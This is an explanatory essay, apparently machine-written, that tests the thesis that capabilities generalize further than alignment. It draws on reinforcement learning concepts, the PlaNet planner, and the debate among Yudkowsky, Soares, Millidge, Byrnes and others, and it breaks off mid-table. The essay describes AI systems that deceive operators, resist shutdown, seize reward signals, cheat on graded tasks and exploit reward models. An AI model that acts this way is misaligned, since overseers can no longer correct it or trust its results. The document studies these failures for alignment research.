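# Testing the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, component by component

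## The claim, and the kind of agent on which it could be tested

"Capabilities generalize further than alignment" is a claim from AI safety research about how AI systems behave in situations unlike those they were trained on. A system's capabilities are what it can do, such as finding a route or writing a working program. Its alignment is the extent to which it uses those capabilities for the ends its developers intended. Each generalizes if it carries over from the training situations to new ones. According to the claim, capabilities carry over to situations where alignment does not, so the system is still good at getting results but no longer gets the ones its developers wanted.

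The usual wording of the claim comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Item 21 of his *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal, ends with the sentence "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." His colleague Nate Soares devoted an essay to the thesis, *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares expects that some team will build an AI that generalizes well enough, and far enough outside its training, to master fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will at the same moment turn out to have been shallow. He calls this point the "sharp left turn". He means intelligence general enough to be dangerous, the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. The AI need not rewrite itself to become smarter.

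Soares illustrates the sharp left turn with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in many video games and simulated worlds. At first, the systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let designated characters remove them from a game (as practice for accepting shutdown), refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. The training that stopped it from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works in the new domains, but the training that made it accept shutdown does not, and it starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that helps.

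Yudkowsky and Soares both attach a condition to the thesis, that capabilities must first "start to generalize far" (Yudkowsky's item 21) or "real well" (Soares). Soares expects this to happen, but the condition still limits the thesis, which makes no prediction about a system that does not stay competent far beyond its training. Good behaviour in such a system is therefore not a counterexample, and Soares says in advance that he will not treat it as one, since he expects AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment right up to the turn. Yudkowsky is less consistent. His item 22 repeats the thesis with a much weaker condition, "once they start to generalize at all", which would cover quite modest agents, including small ones in simulated mazes. An experiment on a small agent therefore bears more directly on item 22 than on item 21.

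Other writers argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. A 2024 essay by Beren Millidge has nearly that claim as its title, and Steven Byrnes lists it among the works he is responding to in his review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*.

### Two readings of "further"

The word "further" is ambiguous. It might mean that, across all the environments where the system could be placed, its competence carries over to more of them than its good conduct does. Or the claim might be that training on varied tasks gives the system robust competence but never the intended goal. On this reading, the system instead learns a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one during training, and the difference shows up later.

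An invented case separates the two readings. Suppose a grower trains a robot to pick ripe apples in an orchard where ripe apples are red and unripe ones are green. The robot learns to pick red apples. It also learns to steer between trees and grip fruit without bruising it, well enough to work in any orchard. If every orchard it ever visits grows varieties that redden only when they ripen, it will behave well everywhere it is competent. The first reading is then false of this robot, but the second is true, because training never gave it the intended goal. This would show only if the robot encountered a variety that reddens weeks before it ripens.

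The reverse can happen too. Imagine a robot that does aim to pick ripe apples, and judges ripeness by pressing the skin. After a hard frost, unripe fruit goes soft, and the robot fills its crate with unripe apples, though it steers and grips as well as ever. Its good conduct has failed while most of its competence remains, even though training gave it the goal the grower wanted. One could fairly object that telling ripe from unripe is itself a skill, so this robot has simply become less competent. The same objection arises whenever someone tries to say which part of an agent holds its capabilities and which part holds its goal.

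Yudkowsky's and Soares's writings support both readings. The OpenMind story, in which shutdown training works for a while and then "falls apart", sounds like the first. But when Soares explains why this should happen, he describes the system's objective as a free parameter that nothing pulls towards the developers' wishes. In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that even hard training on an exact objective creates an inner representation of that objective which the system then pursues. Those remarks fit the second reading better. It seems fair to treat the second as the mechanism they propose and the first as what an observer would see if that mechanism is real, though the orchard cases show that each can occur without the other.

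### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, and it has exact terms for most of what the dispute is about. Developers place an agent, a program that acts, in an environment. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, the agent chooses an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. For the apple robot, the state would cover its position, the fruit around it and the contents of its crate. An action would be a movement of the wheels or gripper, and the reward might be 1 whenever a ripe apple lands in the crate and 0 otherwise. The formal version of this setting is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) defines by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state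 and action, the reward function, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1.

The discount factor sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. The *return* from step t onwards is the discounted sum of rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example of discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps earns 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps earns 0.84, so finishing sooner is slightly better. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. We can also interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

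A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. The *value function* of a policy gives, for every state, the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Newcomers often confuse value with reward, which scores only a single step. A robot at the gate of a laden orchard has earned no reward yet, but its state has a high value because of the rewards still to come. Reward and value are linked because the return at one step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the return at the next (Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁).

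The reward function and the reward model are also easy to confuse. Developers specify the reward function, and the agent receives only its numerical outputs. Model-based agents learn a *reward model*, their own estimate of how much reward a state or action brings, and a *transition model*, their estimate of which state comes next. Model-free agents learn a policy directly, without either model, often using a value function to help train it. Researchers then call the policy the actor and the value function the critic.

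An agent learns from a limited sample of situations. *Distribution shift* is a difference between that sample and the situations the agent meets later, and an agent under such a shift is "off-distribution". Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that two versions of the same neural network, with different internal settings, can do equally well on the training data and still behave differently off-distribution. Which version training produces depends on the kinds of solution the network tends to learn and on chance, such as its random starting point. For example, if the red apples in an orchard are exactly the ripe ones, more training there will not distinguish a network that picks red apples from one that picks ripe apples.

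### One decision of a planning agent

PlaNet (Deep Planning Network) is a convenient example of a model-based agent because its parts are easy to tell apart. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the agent and used it to control simulated bodies from camera images alone. In one task, a pole hangs from a cart, and the agent must push the cart back and forth until the pole stands upright.

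At each decision, the agent first estimates the current state. A single 64-by-64-pixel image shows the pole's angle but not its speed, and because the camera is fixed, the cart may be out of view. So a network called the encoder combines the newest image with earlier images and actions to produce the estimate, which is a compact list of numbers. From then on, the agent works only with such lists and doesn't need to generate images of what it would see.

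The next component is the planner, a search procedure with no learned parts. It draws 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions each. In the first round, it draws every action from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the sequences are close to random.

The transition model then predicts each candidate's next state from the estimated state and the first action, the following state from that prediction and the second action, and so on to the end of the sequence. The reward model assigns an expected reward to every predicted state, and the sum is the candidate's score. The planner keeps the 100 best candidates, shifts its distribution to match them, and draws another 1,000. After ten rounds it has compared 10,000 sequences, using 120,000 predicted steps to make a single decision.

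The agent then carries out one action, the average first move of the best sequences in the last round (in the pole task, it repeats that move for eight simulator ticks). It discards the rest of the plan, takes in the new image and starts the search again from scratch. Replanning at every step lets it correct itself when the transition model's predictions turn out wrong.

PlaNet has no policy network and no value function. Anything that would happen after the twelfth action is missing from the score, and Hafner and colleagues suggest a learned value function to fill the gap. With that addition, and with discounting, the score of a candidate becomes

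r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ¹¹r̂₁₂ + γ¹²V̂(ŝ₁₂)

where the hats mark the agent's own estimates. The states ŝ come from the transition model, the rewards r̂ from the reward model and the final term V̂ from the value function. A mistake in any of the three can change which candidate wins.

### Two ways to fail off-distribution

An agent that did well in training can fail outside the training distribution by behaving incompetently, or by competently advancing a high-level goal other than the intended one. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) call the first failure *capability misgeneralization* and the second *goal misgeneralization*.

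Shah and colleagues show a single agent failing both ways. The agent moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and coloured spheres, and it earns reward for visiting the spheres in the right order, which it does not know at the start. During training, an expert bot visits them in that order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is capability misgeneralization. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though the developers had only ever rewarded the correct order and the agent could observe its past reward. An agent that stood still would usually have ended with a reward of 0 or 1, so failing competently was much worse here than getting stuck.

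Goal misgeneralization also has a mathematical definition for reinforcement learning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective R from the behavioural objective R′ that the agent appears to optimize. Their best-known agent, for example, runs past the coin that earned its reward in training. To define "appears to optimize", they compare two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the path came from something pursuing a reward function, with all candidate reward functions weighted by their prior plausibility. The second is that it came from a "device", a fixed policy that pursues nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low but the paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second.

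Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform well there. Otherwise they count the failure as one of capability. They offer this test of capability as provisional, and it seems to leave some room for argument about how much tuning counts as a little.

Neither definition requires looking inside the agent, so both apply to a network of any design. The drawback is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. Langosco and colleagues concede that objectives other than the ones they propose might explain what their own agents did.

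### Why separate parts look useful

That difficulty is hard to overcome with a single undivided network. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, but they say it is an open question how much existing networks do this. If the network goes wrong in a new setting, a researcher has no obvious place to check whether it predicted the result poorly or predicted it well but scored it wrongly.

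In a planner like PlaNet, the forecast and the score are separate outputs. A researcher can put the agent in a changed environment and compare the transition model's predictions with the actual next states, and the reward model's scores with the true rewards. Hafner and colleagues also ran their planner with the true simulator in place of the learned models, to estimate the best performance it could reach. This scored 850 against PlaNet's 821 on a pole task, 825 against 700 on a finger-spinning task, and 656 against 662 on a running task, so the learned models lowered the agent's score on the first two tasks but not on the third. That comparison replaced all the learned parts together and involved no distribution shift, but one could replace one part at a time off-distribution and measure how much of the lost return each replacement recovers.

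This looks like a test of the thesis because Langosco and colleagues note in passing that capabilities and goals "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding the reward function. Ngo and colleagues reason similarly. They argue that a better transition model should reduce capability misgeneralization, but that if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. If the correspondence holds, the thesis implies a measurable result, that under a large shift the transition model stays accurate while the reward model becomes inaccurate. The two readings call for different measurements. On the first, one would increase the shift gradually and track which model's errors grow faster. On the second, the reward model has fitted a proxy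 from the start, and checking it on training data won't reveal this, because the proxy and the intended objective give the same values there.

The word "roughly" matters a lot, however. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about agents that set their own intermediate targets, points out that evaluating a target already draws on capability, because it includes working out whether and how the agent can reach it.

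## Why competence might extrapolate further than goals, and why it might not

Developers fit a transition model and a reward model to data from the same training runs, so it isn't obvious why one should stay more accurate than the other in a new environment. Yudkowsky, Soares and others who defend the thesis have given several reasons. These tend to be presented together, but any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. Some concern what corrects an agent's beliefs, and others concern where its goals come from or what the training process favours.

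### Reality corrects false beliefs

In item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, just before he states the thesis, Yudkowsky argues that reality "hits back" at false beliefs but not at unintended goals. Developers train a network by adjusting its weights step by step, usually with *gradient descent*, to reduce its *loss*, a measure of its errors on the training data. If a network predicts that a pole will swing left and the pole swings right, the loss goes up, and the next adjustment makes that mistake less likely. A bad way of forming beliefs also leads to bad predictions, so training improves that too. Because there is only one true answer to what the environment is like, all these corrections move the network toward it.

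Yudkowsky thinks goals are different because there are endlessly many of them, and many are stable, meaning an agent that had them would keep them after reflection. If an agent's goal matches the loss on the training cases but not elsewhere, nothing corrects the goal.

In an agent with separate parts, we can see where each correction would come from. In simplified form, the two losses are

‖ŝₜ₊₁ − sₜ₊₁‖² for the transition model, and

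(r̂ₜ − rₜ)² for the reward model.

The environment supplies the true next state at every step, whether or not anyone is watching, and the designers' reward function supplies the true reward. Both are available during training, so both models receive corrections. A commenter on Ramana Kumar's *Will Capabilities Generalise More?* (2022), a post that collects arguments about the thesis, objected that developers also train on data about people's preferences, so alignment "hits back" too, and the two forces look equally strong.

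Another commenter replied that only the loss function provides corrective feedback, and that it doesn't capture what people want. An AI that deceives its human raters gets better ratings, and one that seizes control of the button that delivers its reward gets the most reward. When someone asked what it would mean for a reward to capture what people want, a third participant used tic-tac-toe as an example. The reward is +1 if X wins, −1 if O wins and 0 otherwise, and the designer wants X to win in as few turns as possible. But without discounting, a slow win earns as much as a quick one. A designer could easily overlook that if the agent happened to win quickly in training.

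So the difference during training is in the quality of the two signals. The environment always supplies the true next state, but a reward function may not match what its designers want.

This still doesn't show that the transition model will do better *off-distribution*. Suppose the apple robot has only worked in dry orchards. Its wheels have never slipped, so no loss has penalized the belief that wheels always grip. That belief is right on the training cases and wrong beyond them, which is the condition Yudkowsky ascribes to goals. When it rains, the transition model will mispredict, and if the developers have frozen its weights, nothing will correct it.

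The asymmetry could return if the robot kept learning after deployment, because it would observe its own skids and update even if nobody was supplying rewards. It could also return if the robot had learned something general about friction in the first place. Yudkowsky's claim that the environment has a single true description makes this more plausible, since the same physics governs wet and dry ground, while no law of nature ties redness to ripeness. Whether a given network learns friction in general or just "wheels grip" is an empirical question. As an argument about beliefs, then, Yudkowsky's premise is strong for agents that keep learning and doubtful for agents with fixed weights.

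The discussion under Kumar's post also considered whether developers could notice when a reward signal goes wrong, fix it and repeat. The opening commenter argued that whatever people use to notice problems is then the real feedback signal, and that it is faulty too. In the commenter's view, people often can't tell where a problem occurred even in hindsight, and what they say they want differs from what they choose and from what they later wish they had chosen. An opponent thought that such inconsistency mostly affects borderline cases, and that people will reliably say they don't want to be killed.

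A commenter who posts as TurnTrout objected more fundamentally that reward is an input that reshapes an agent's thinking, and the agent doesn't have to end up wanting it. If developers penalize an AI whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to be honest wherever a human would lie, or something much stranger, but it need not learn to seek reward. After a conversation in person, TurnTrout accepted a narrower claim, that without some theory to interpret what they see, developers can't work out alignment just by watching whether an AI does good things and adjusting its training. This claim is about the training process and would hold even if beliefs and goals generalized equally well.

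### Many tasks teach the same lessons

Soares argues that an AI trained on varied tasks benefits from the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, whatever it is learning to do. He compares the structure behind those lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for apples and for anything else one can count. Good capabilities are therefore like an "attractor well", into which training slides from many different starting points. This well does not determine the system's objective, and no comparable well pulls the objective toward what the developers want.

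PlaNet is an almost literal example of this idea. Replacing its reward model with one that gives high scores to a fallen pole would make the agent try to drop the pole, using the same search procedure and transition model.

The variety of tasks also affects how much data each part can learn from. Suppose the grower gives the robot 50 jobs in the same orchards, such as picking, pruning and hauling, for 100 hours each. Wheels and branches behave the same way whatever the job, so the transition model can learn from all 5,000 hours, but the reward model for picking can use only the 100 hours spent picking. This point about the training process seems to be the most solid part of Soares's argument.

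The goal is "free" in the sense that almost any goal is compatible with great competence, as the swapped reward model shows. But that doesn't mean the goal will be wrong. The argument also needs the goal to be free in a second sense, that training leaves it undetermined. Whether it does depends on the training data and on what the network tends to learn from them. For example, a hundred hours of picking may be enough to teach the network to pick ripe apples rather than red ones if some of the red apples were unripe.

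Recent findings on language models suggest that something does shape how a model's goals generalize, though it doesn't reliably favour the intended goal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), Owain Evans and colleagues trained an aligned model to write insecure code in 2025, and the model then behaved badly in general. It suggested that a bored user try expired medications, and it named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Some people in AI safety, including Yudkowsky, speculated that this was good news, because a few examples of good conduct might spread as widely as the one narrow vice had, since the model already has a concept of good and bad from the human text it learned from.

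Later results complicate this hope. Astral Codex Ten also describes an experiment of August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including malformed ones that encourage cheating. The model cheated and hacked on graded tasks. On tasks that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But its bad conduct had spread to everything that looked like a graded task. When the researchers said in the prompt that they would grade the answer, and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do what it otherwise refused.

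OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives an early negative result for deliberate attempts to instil good conduct. The researchers trained a model on "aligned documents" before the final stages of its training and compared it with one trained on misaligned documents. The two models scored differently on tests similar to the training documents, but the gap narrowed as the tests became less similar to them. On realistic chat and agent tasks, the scores were not substantially different.

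These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's goals are an entirely free parameter. If nothing pulled on those goals, training a model to write bad code would not make it broadly malicious. But the findings don't show that goals naturally settle on what developers want either. The direction of the pull varies with the training, and in OpenAI's case its effect weakened with distance from that training.

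Soares also makes the stronger claim that growing competence actively breaks alignment. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on, and a more capable system is better at seeing that reason. He expects that reason to override trained habits such as accepting shutdown. This part of the argument is about goals, and it depends on whether training shaped the system's goals or only its habits. Suppose the apple robot's reward model counts only apples, and the robot lets people switch it off out of habit. As its transition model improves, its planner will discover that a switched-off robot picks nothing, and the plan will conflict with the habit. But if the reward model itself gives a high score to accepting shutdown, a better planner will get better at accepting it. Soares assumes the first situation is the normal one, which may be right but is close to what he set out to prove.

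### A capable agent repairs its own errors

Defenders of the thesis also argue that a capable agent has more reason to correct its skills than its goals. Suppose the robot trained on level ground and brakes too late on slopes, so it slides past trees and fills fewer crates. Because it wants full crates, it has a reason to find and fix the mistake, and it needs no help from its developers. Now suppose it also learned to want red apples when the grower wanted ripe ones. A crate of red, unripe apples is a success by the robot's own standard. It may understand that the grower is disappointed, but this gives it no reason to change unless it already cares what the grower wants. Developers could try to train it to care, but that would be one more goal that training could get slightly wrong.

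This argument concerns beliefs and goals after training, and it has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning. At every step the agent can compare the predicted next state with the one it observes. It can also check its value function. Each return contains the next one, so V̂(s) should be close to r̂ + γV̂(s′), where s′ is the next state, and the agent can adjust V̂ when it isn't. But this check relies on the agent's own reward model. If the reward model scores redness, the adjusted value function will accurately predict future redness. To find the error in the reward model itself, the agent needs true rewards, which come from the designers.

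The argument holds only if the agent keeps learning and the designers' rewards have stopped or become unreliable. If true rewards keep arriving, the reward model can recover from a shift just as the transition model can.

The self-repair argument has another limit. The robot in the frosty orchard aims at ripe apples and judges ripeness by softness, so after a frost it picks unripe fruit. It has a reason to correct its judgement, because if it learned that frozen apples never turn sweet, it would stop trusting its sense of touch, just as the other robot would relearn how to brake. An agent whose goal refers to something in the world can discover that it has misidentified that thing. The argument therefore applies only to mistakes about *which* thing to pursue, not to mistakes in recognizing it. Unfortunately, both kinds of mistake look the same in a reward model, because each gives an unripe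 apple too high a score.

### What evolution shows

Defenders of the thesis usually support it with the one case we have of an optimization process producing general intelligence, human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes with high *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is roughly the number of copies of an individual's genes that reach later generations through its own offspring and those of its relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. Soares says they couldn't have done these things for the sake of fitness, because they couldn't reason about anything so abstract. Humans can, but they did not start to eat and mate for the sake of their genes. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of food. Their competence, meanwhile, extended to Moon landings, although their ancestors were never selected for rocket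 engineering.

Soares also uses evolution to explain why he isn't reassured when AI systems do well on tests of moral judgement. Chimpanzees are better than squirrels at following human cues, but that is no reason to think that chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of fitness.

Byrnes describes a dispute over whether human goals failed to generalize. By his account, Kaj Sotala argues that evolution gave humans drives for sweetness, food and sex, and that these drives still work as they always did. He reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace grant that most countries have birth rates well below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman. They argue that humans have still done well by the standard of fitness, since they have not died out, most people still want children, and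 their descendants may one day settle other planets. Byrnes himself stresses that people don't explicitly want to maximize their fitness, because if they did, they would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

Byrnes retells the story with a designer. A demigod, Ev, builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants each one to have high fitness. She gives them a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, tests them in Pleistocene Africa, finds they do well, and comes back in 2025. The ice cream, video games and birth control surprise her. Byrnes says whether she would be pleased overall depends on what one decides she wanted. If humans replaced their DNA with a better artificial molecule, she might think they had kept to the plan or that they had ruined it.

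The question has no answer for evolution either. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires an intended objective, and evolution had none. Selection just happened to increase a certain quantity. So the argument over whether humans are "aligned" with evolution probably can't be settled. Humans do show that strong optimization for a quantity can produce a very capable mind that doesn't have that quantity as its goal, but we can't infer from one case how often this happens.

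Quintin Pope doubts that even this much carries over to AI. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023), he points out that evolution shaped people only indirectly. It selected genomes, which build brains that can learn, and those brains acquire their values over a lifetime. AI developers train the whole system directly. Byrnes agrees and prefers an analogy in which the genome corresponds to the code that runs the training, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training itself. Evolution corresponds at most to a search over a few settings in that code. He therefore has Ev design drives, which is closer to what AI developers do.

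Pope's objection about the training process weakens the inference from evolution's failure to a similar failure of gradient descent, but it isn't evidence that gradient descent will succeed. Direct access to the weights helps only if developers know how to change them. They can't learn that from an orchard where every red apple is ripe, because a model that seeks red apples and one that seeks ripe apples would behave the same there.

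He also argues against the idea that AI will make a sudden leap like the one humans made. He thinks humans leapt ahead because they could pass ideas to each other at a far higher rate than other animals could. Language models already learn from human ideas at a high rate, so they have already made that particular jump. If he is right, the thesis may still be true, but its condition, that capabilities "start to generalize far", would be met gradually, giving developers time to notice failures and respond.

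### Judging an outcome is easier than producing it

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues for the opposite thesis, based on a different asymmetry. When language models are trained with human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the policy then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Millidge started from a passing conjecture, in a paper on this kind of training, that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy. He thinks this is true quite generally, because it is easier to recognize a good outcome than to find a way to it. For example, checking a proof takes far less work than discovering one, and young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

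In his summary of Millidge and Pope, Byrnes says that if people can give an AI preferences at all, those preferences can cover things that neither the people nor the AI can yet do. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is certainly against making one.

Some of the support comes from engineering practice. Reward models are often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of the large network that does everything else, and they work well without much training effort. For Millidge this is some evidence that reward modelling is the easier job. With a linear layer, the predicted reward is

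r̂(s) = w · h(s)

where h(s) is the large network's internal description of the situation and w is a short list of learned weights. This does show that a reward is easy to fit once the description is good. It tells us less about what happens under a distribution shift. If the network describes a new situation badly, the reward will be wrong along with everything else, and if w gives weight to redness, the reward can be wrong even when the description is perfect.

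Millidge also argues that uncertainty does less harm when an AI is judging outcomes than when it is acting. An AI that isn't sure whether an outcome is good can assume that it's bad and usually do fine, whereas an agent that has to act must handle the uncertainty in just the right way. This caution would protect against strange situations but do little about a proxy. A reward model that has learned to score redness isn't uncertain about a red, unripe apple, because the apple looks like thousands of others that earned a reward.

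The comparison with proofs has a similar gap. A proof checker has the right criterion built in, and Millidge's argument shows that applying a correct criterion is easier than satisfying it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the AI will have the correct criterion, or that it will act on it if it does. Read strictly, Millidge's case is about the AI's ability to tell what people would approve of, which is a kind of belief. A conclusion about goals needs the further premise that this ability will govern what the AI does.

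The evidence has come to favor his prediction that language models would learn to understand human values with almost no extra effort, because people write about their values all the time. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says that training on human text now yields a system that "understands human values fairly innately". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further and thinks that models inherit humanlike *motivations* from that training.

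It is much less clear whether the ability governs behaviour. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a current AI that converses with users, apologizes to them and seems eager to obey does not control the part that writes the code. He compares the conversational part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted good relations with the Soviet Union and learned of the German invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky's evidence is his own experience with two models and his reading of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, not a controlled experiment. But if he is right, Millidge could be correct about judgement and the thesis could still be correct about conduct.

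That gap can't arise in a planner like PlaNet, because the planner only searches for sequences that the reward model scores highly. Millidge says that making a model-based agent plan for a given value function is trivial, but that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of an agent that acts without planning. He also concedes a problem that does affect planners. A reward model can have weak spots, and a policy that optimizes directly against it may find them, especially if the policy is the more powerful network.

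Suppose that 1,000 candidate plans are equally good, and that the agent's score for each includes an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The plan with the highest score will be overrated by about 3.2σ on average. The errors of a real reward model aren't independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but the harder an agent searches, the more its choice depends on where the scores are too high. A reward model that judges ordinary outcomes well may therefore still fail on the outcomes that the planner selects. The same is true of errors in the transition model, since a plan can look good because the agent wrongly predicts where it leads. This is a serious difficulty for Millidge, but it doesn't by itself favour the thesis.

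### How much the AI learns without supervision

In January 2025, Byrnes tried to reconcile the two sides. He thinks they have different kinds of AI in mind, which differ in what he calls *autonomous learning*. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, improved in a similar way, but it had a perfect simulator of the game to determine who had won. Mathematicians built their subject without such a simulator. They relied on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas fit together, which improves with practice.

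According to Byrnes, open-ended progress of this kind needs ways to generate new ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. An AI with all three would keep discovering new options and so keep moving itself into situations unlike its training, which Byrnes calls a self-generated distribution shift. Its competence would survive the shift because it could keep testing its ideas and plans against the world, but it would have no comparable test of which outcomes are *good*. This is Yudkowsky's premise again, and it is strongest when applied to an agent that never stops learning.

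This kind of learning depends on the same asymmetry that Millidge appeals to. Byrnes quotes Pope's remark that autonomous learning requires a "generator-discriminator gap", meaning that the agent must be better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. It can then produce many, keep the best and train on those. If judging is easier than producing, an AI can also use the difference to increase its own competence, so Millidge's premise favours his conclusion less clearly than it first seems to. It matters what the AI is judging, and whether it uses its developers' standard or its own.

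Byrnes thinks the optimists have a good case when humans are in the loop. People have a chance to respond to each new option the AI finds, and Millidge's argument implies that they can usually say what they think of it. Byrnes doesn't expect this arrangement to last, because he expects developers to build AI that runs the whole process alone. Good motives might survive that change if the AI applies its inventiveness only to its assigned task, but it might also look for new ways to satisfy its own drives, as humans did when they invented ice cream. Byrnes considers this step neither fine by default nor doomed. He leans pessimistic about whether developers could do better than Ev by engineering the AI's explicit goals.

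He adds that an AI that faithfully follows human preferences may not be enough. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses even though, in his view, the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs the benefits. Because governments want this research, an AI that shared their preferences would help with it. To talk them out of it, an AI would need some other source of good judgement, which Millidge's argument doesn't provide.

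A commenter answered that Byrnes had left out two reasons for optimism. Evolution gave humans only a few crude drives, whereas developers give a language model millions of examples of human judgement, including case law and philosophy. And if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can correct problems as they arise. Byrnes replied that the shift he has in mind has not happened yet, so the behaviour of present models can't settle the question.

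His reconciliation is partly persuasive, but it uses "autonomy" to mean both continued learning and the absence of human feedback, and an agent can have one without the other. If the agent keeps learning and people keep scoring its results, both its transition model and its reward model can be corrected. If it keeps learning but the scoring stops, only the transition model can be corrected, and the thesis is strongest in this case. If the developers freeze the weights, as they often do before testing an agent in a new environment, neither model can be corrected, and which one holds up better depends entirely on what each had learned by the end of training.

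## Which component stands for capability and which for the goal

We can test predictions about "capabilities" and "alignment" only after we say which part of an agent holds each. The obvious proposal is to put capability in the transition model and the goal in the reward model. Langosco and colleagues state it in a single clause while comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a network learns to label examples. When an image classifier mislabels an unfamiliar picture, it is hard to say whether it failed to detect what was in the picture or had learned a different criterion for labeling. A Markov decision process, by contrast, has separate functions for what happens next and what earns reward, so an agent can model the first correctly and still get the second wrong.

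However, this division describes the environment, and an agent need not have a part for each function. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no transition model or reward model, and the researchers inferred each agent's goal from where it went.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose separating the goal from capability during training. One network, the reward model, learns from people's feedback what to achieve, and a policy learns how to achieve it. They argue that if we understand the reward model, we know what the agent is optimizing for. They also note that when a policy stops working after a distribution shift, developers can sometimes repair it with further training if the reward model is still intact. This is a decent reason to associate the reward model with the goal. Repairing a reward model from an intact policy is harder, because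 a policy's behaviour in training usually fits several objectives.

### Why a better transition model can do harm

Ngo and colleagues warn that when the reward model is biased, a better transition model can make goal misgeneralization worse. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the apple robot's reward model counts red apples, and the robot arrives in an orchard where apples can redden before they ripen. The near tree has 6 ripe red apples. A tree across a stream has 10 red apples, none of them ripe. The robot's transition model wrongly predicts that the robot would get stuck in the stream, so the far tree scores 0, the near tree scores 6, and the grower gets 6 ripe apples. The developers then correct the transition model. The far tree now scores 10, so the robot crosses the stream, and the grower gets 10 unripe apples he can't sell.

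Ngo and colleagues claim only that this *can* happen. If the old transition model had steered the robot into a ditch on its way to the near tree, correcting it would have helped. The effect of a correction depends on whether the mistakes had been keeping the robot away from outcomes that the reward model overrates.

The example also shows why we can't judge an agent's reward model by how often the agent competently does the wrong thing. A third robot might want the far tree, underestimate the stream and get stuck. By Ngo and colleagues' definitions, this is capability misgeneralization. If we corrected the robot's transition model, it would reach the unripe apples. That would be goal misgeneralization, even though its reward model hadn't changed.

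An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, which Leike and colleagues reproduce, shows a related effect in which the policy improves rather than the transition model. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The agent's return according to the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. The game had not changed, but the agent had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

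Ngo and colleagues' argument assumes that developers can improve one model and leave the other alone. Whether they can depends on the agent's design.

### Four designs compared

The table compares PlaNet with three other kinds of agent.

| Design | What developers train each part to do | What chooses actions after training | Best candidate for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
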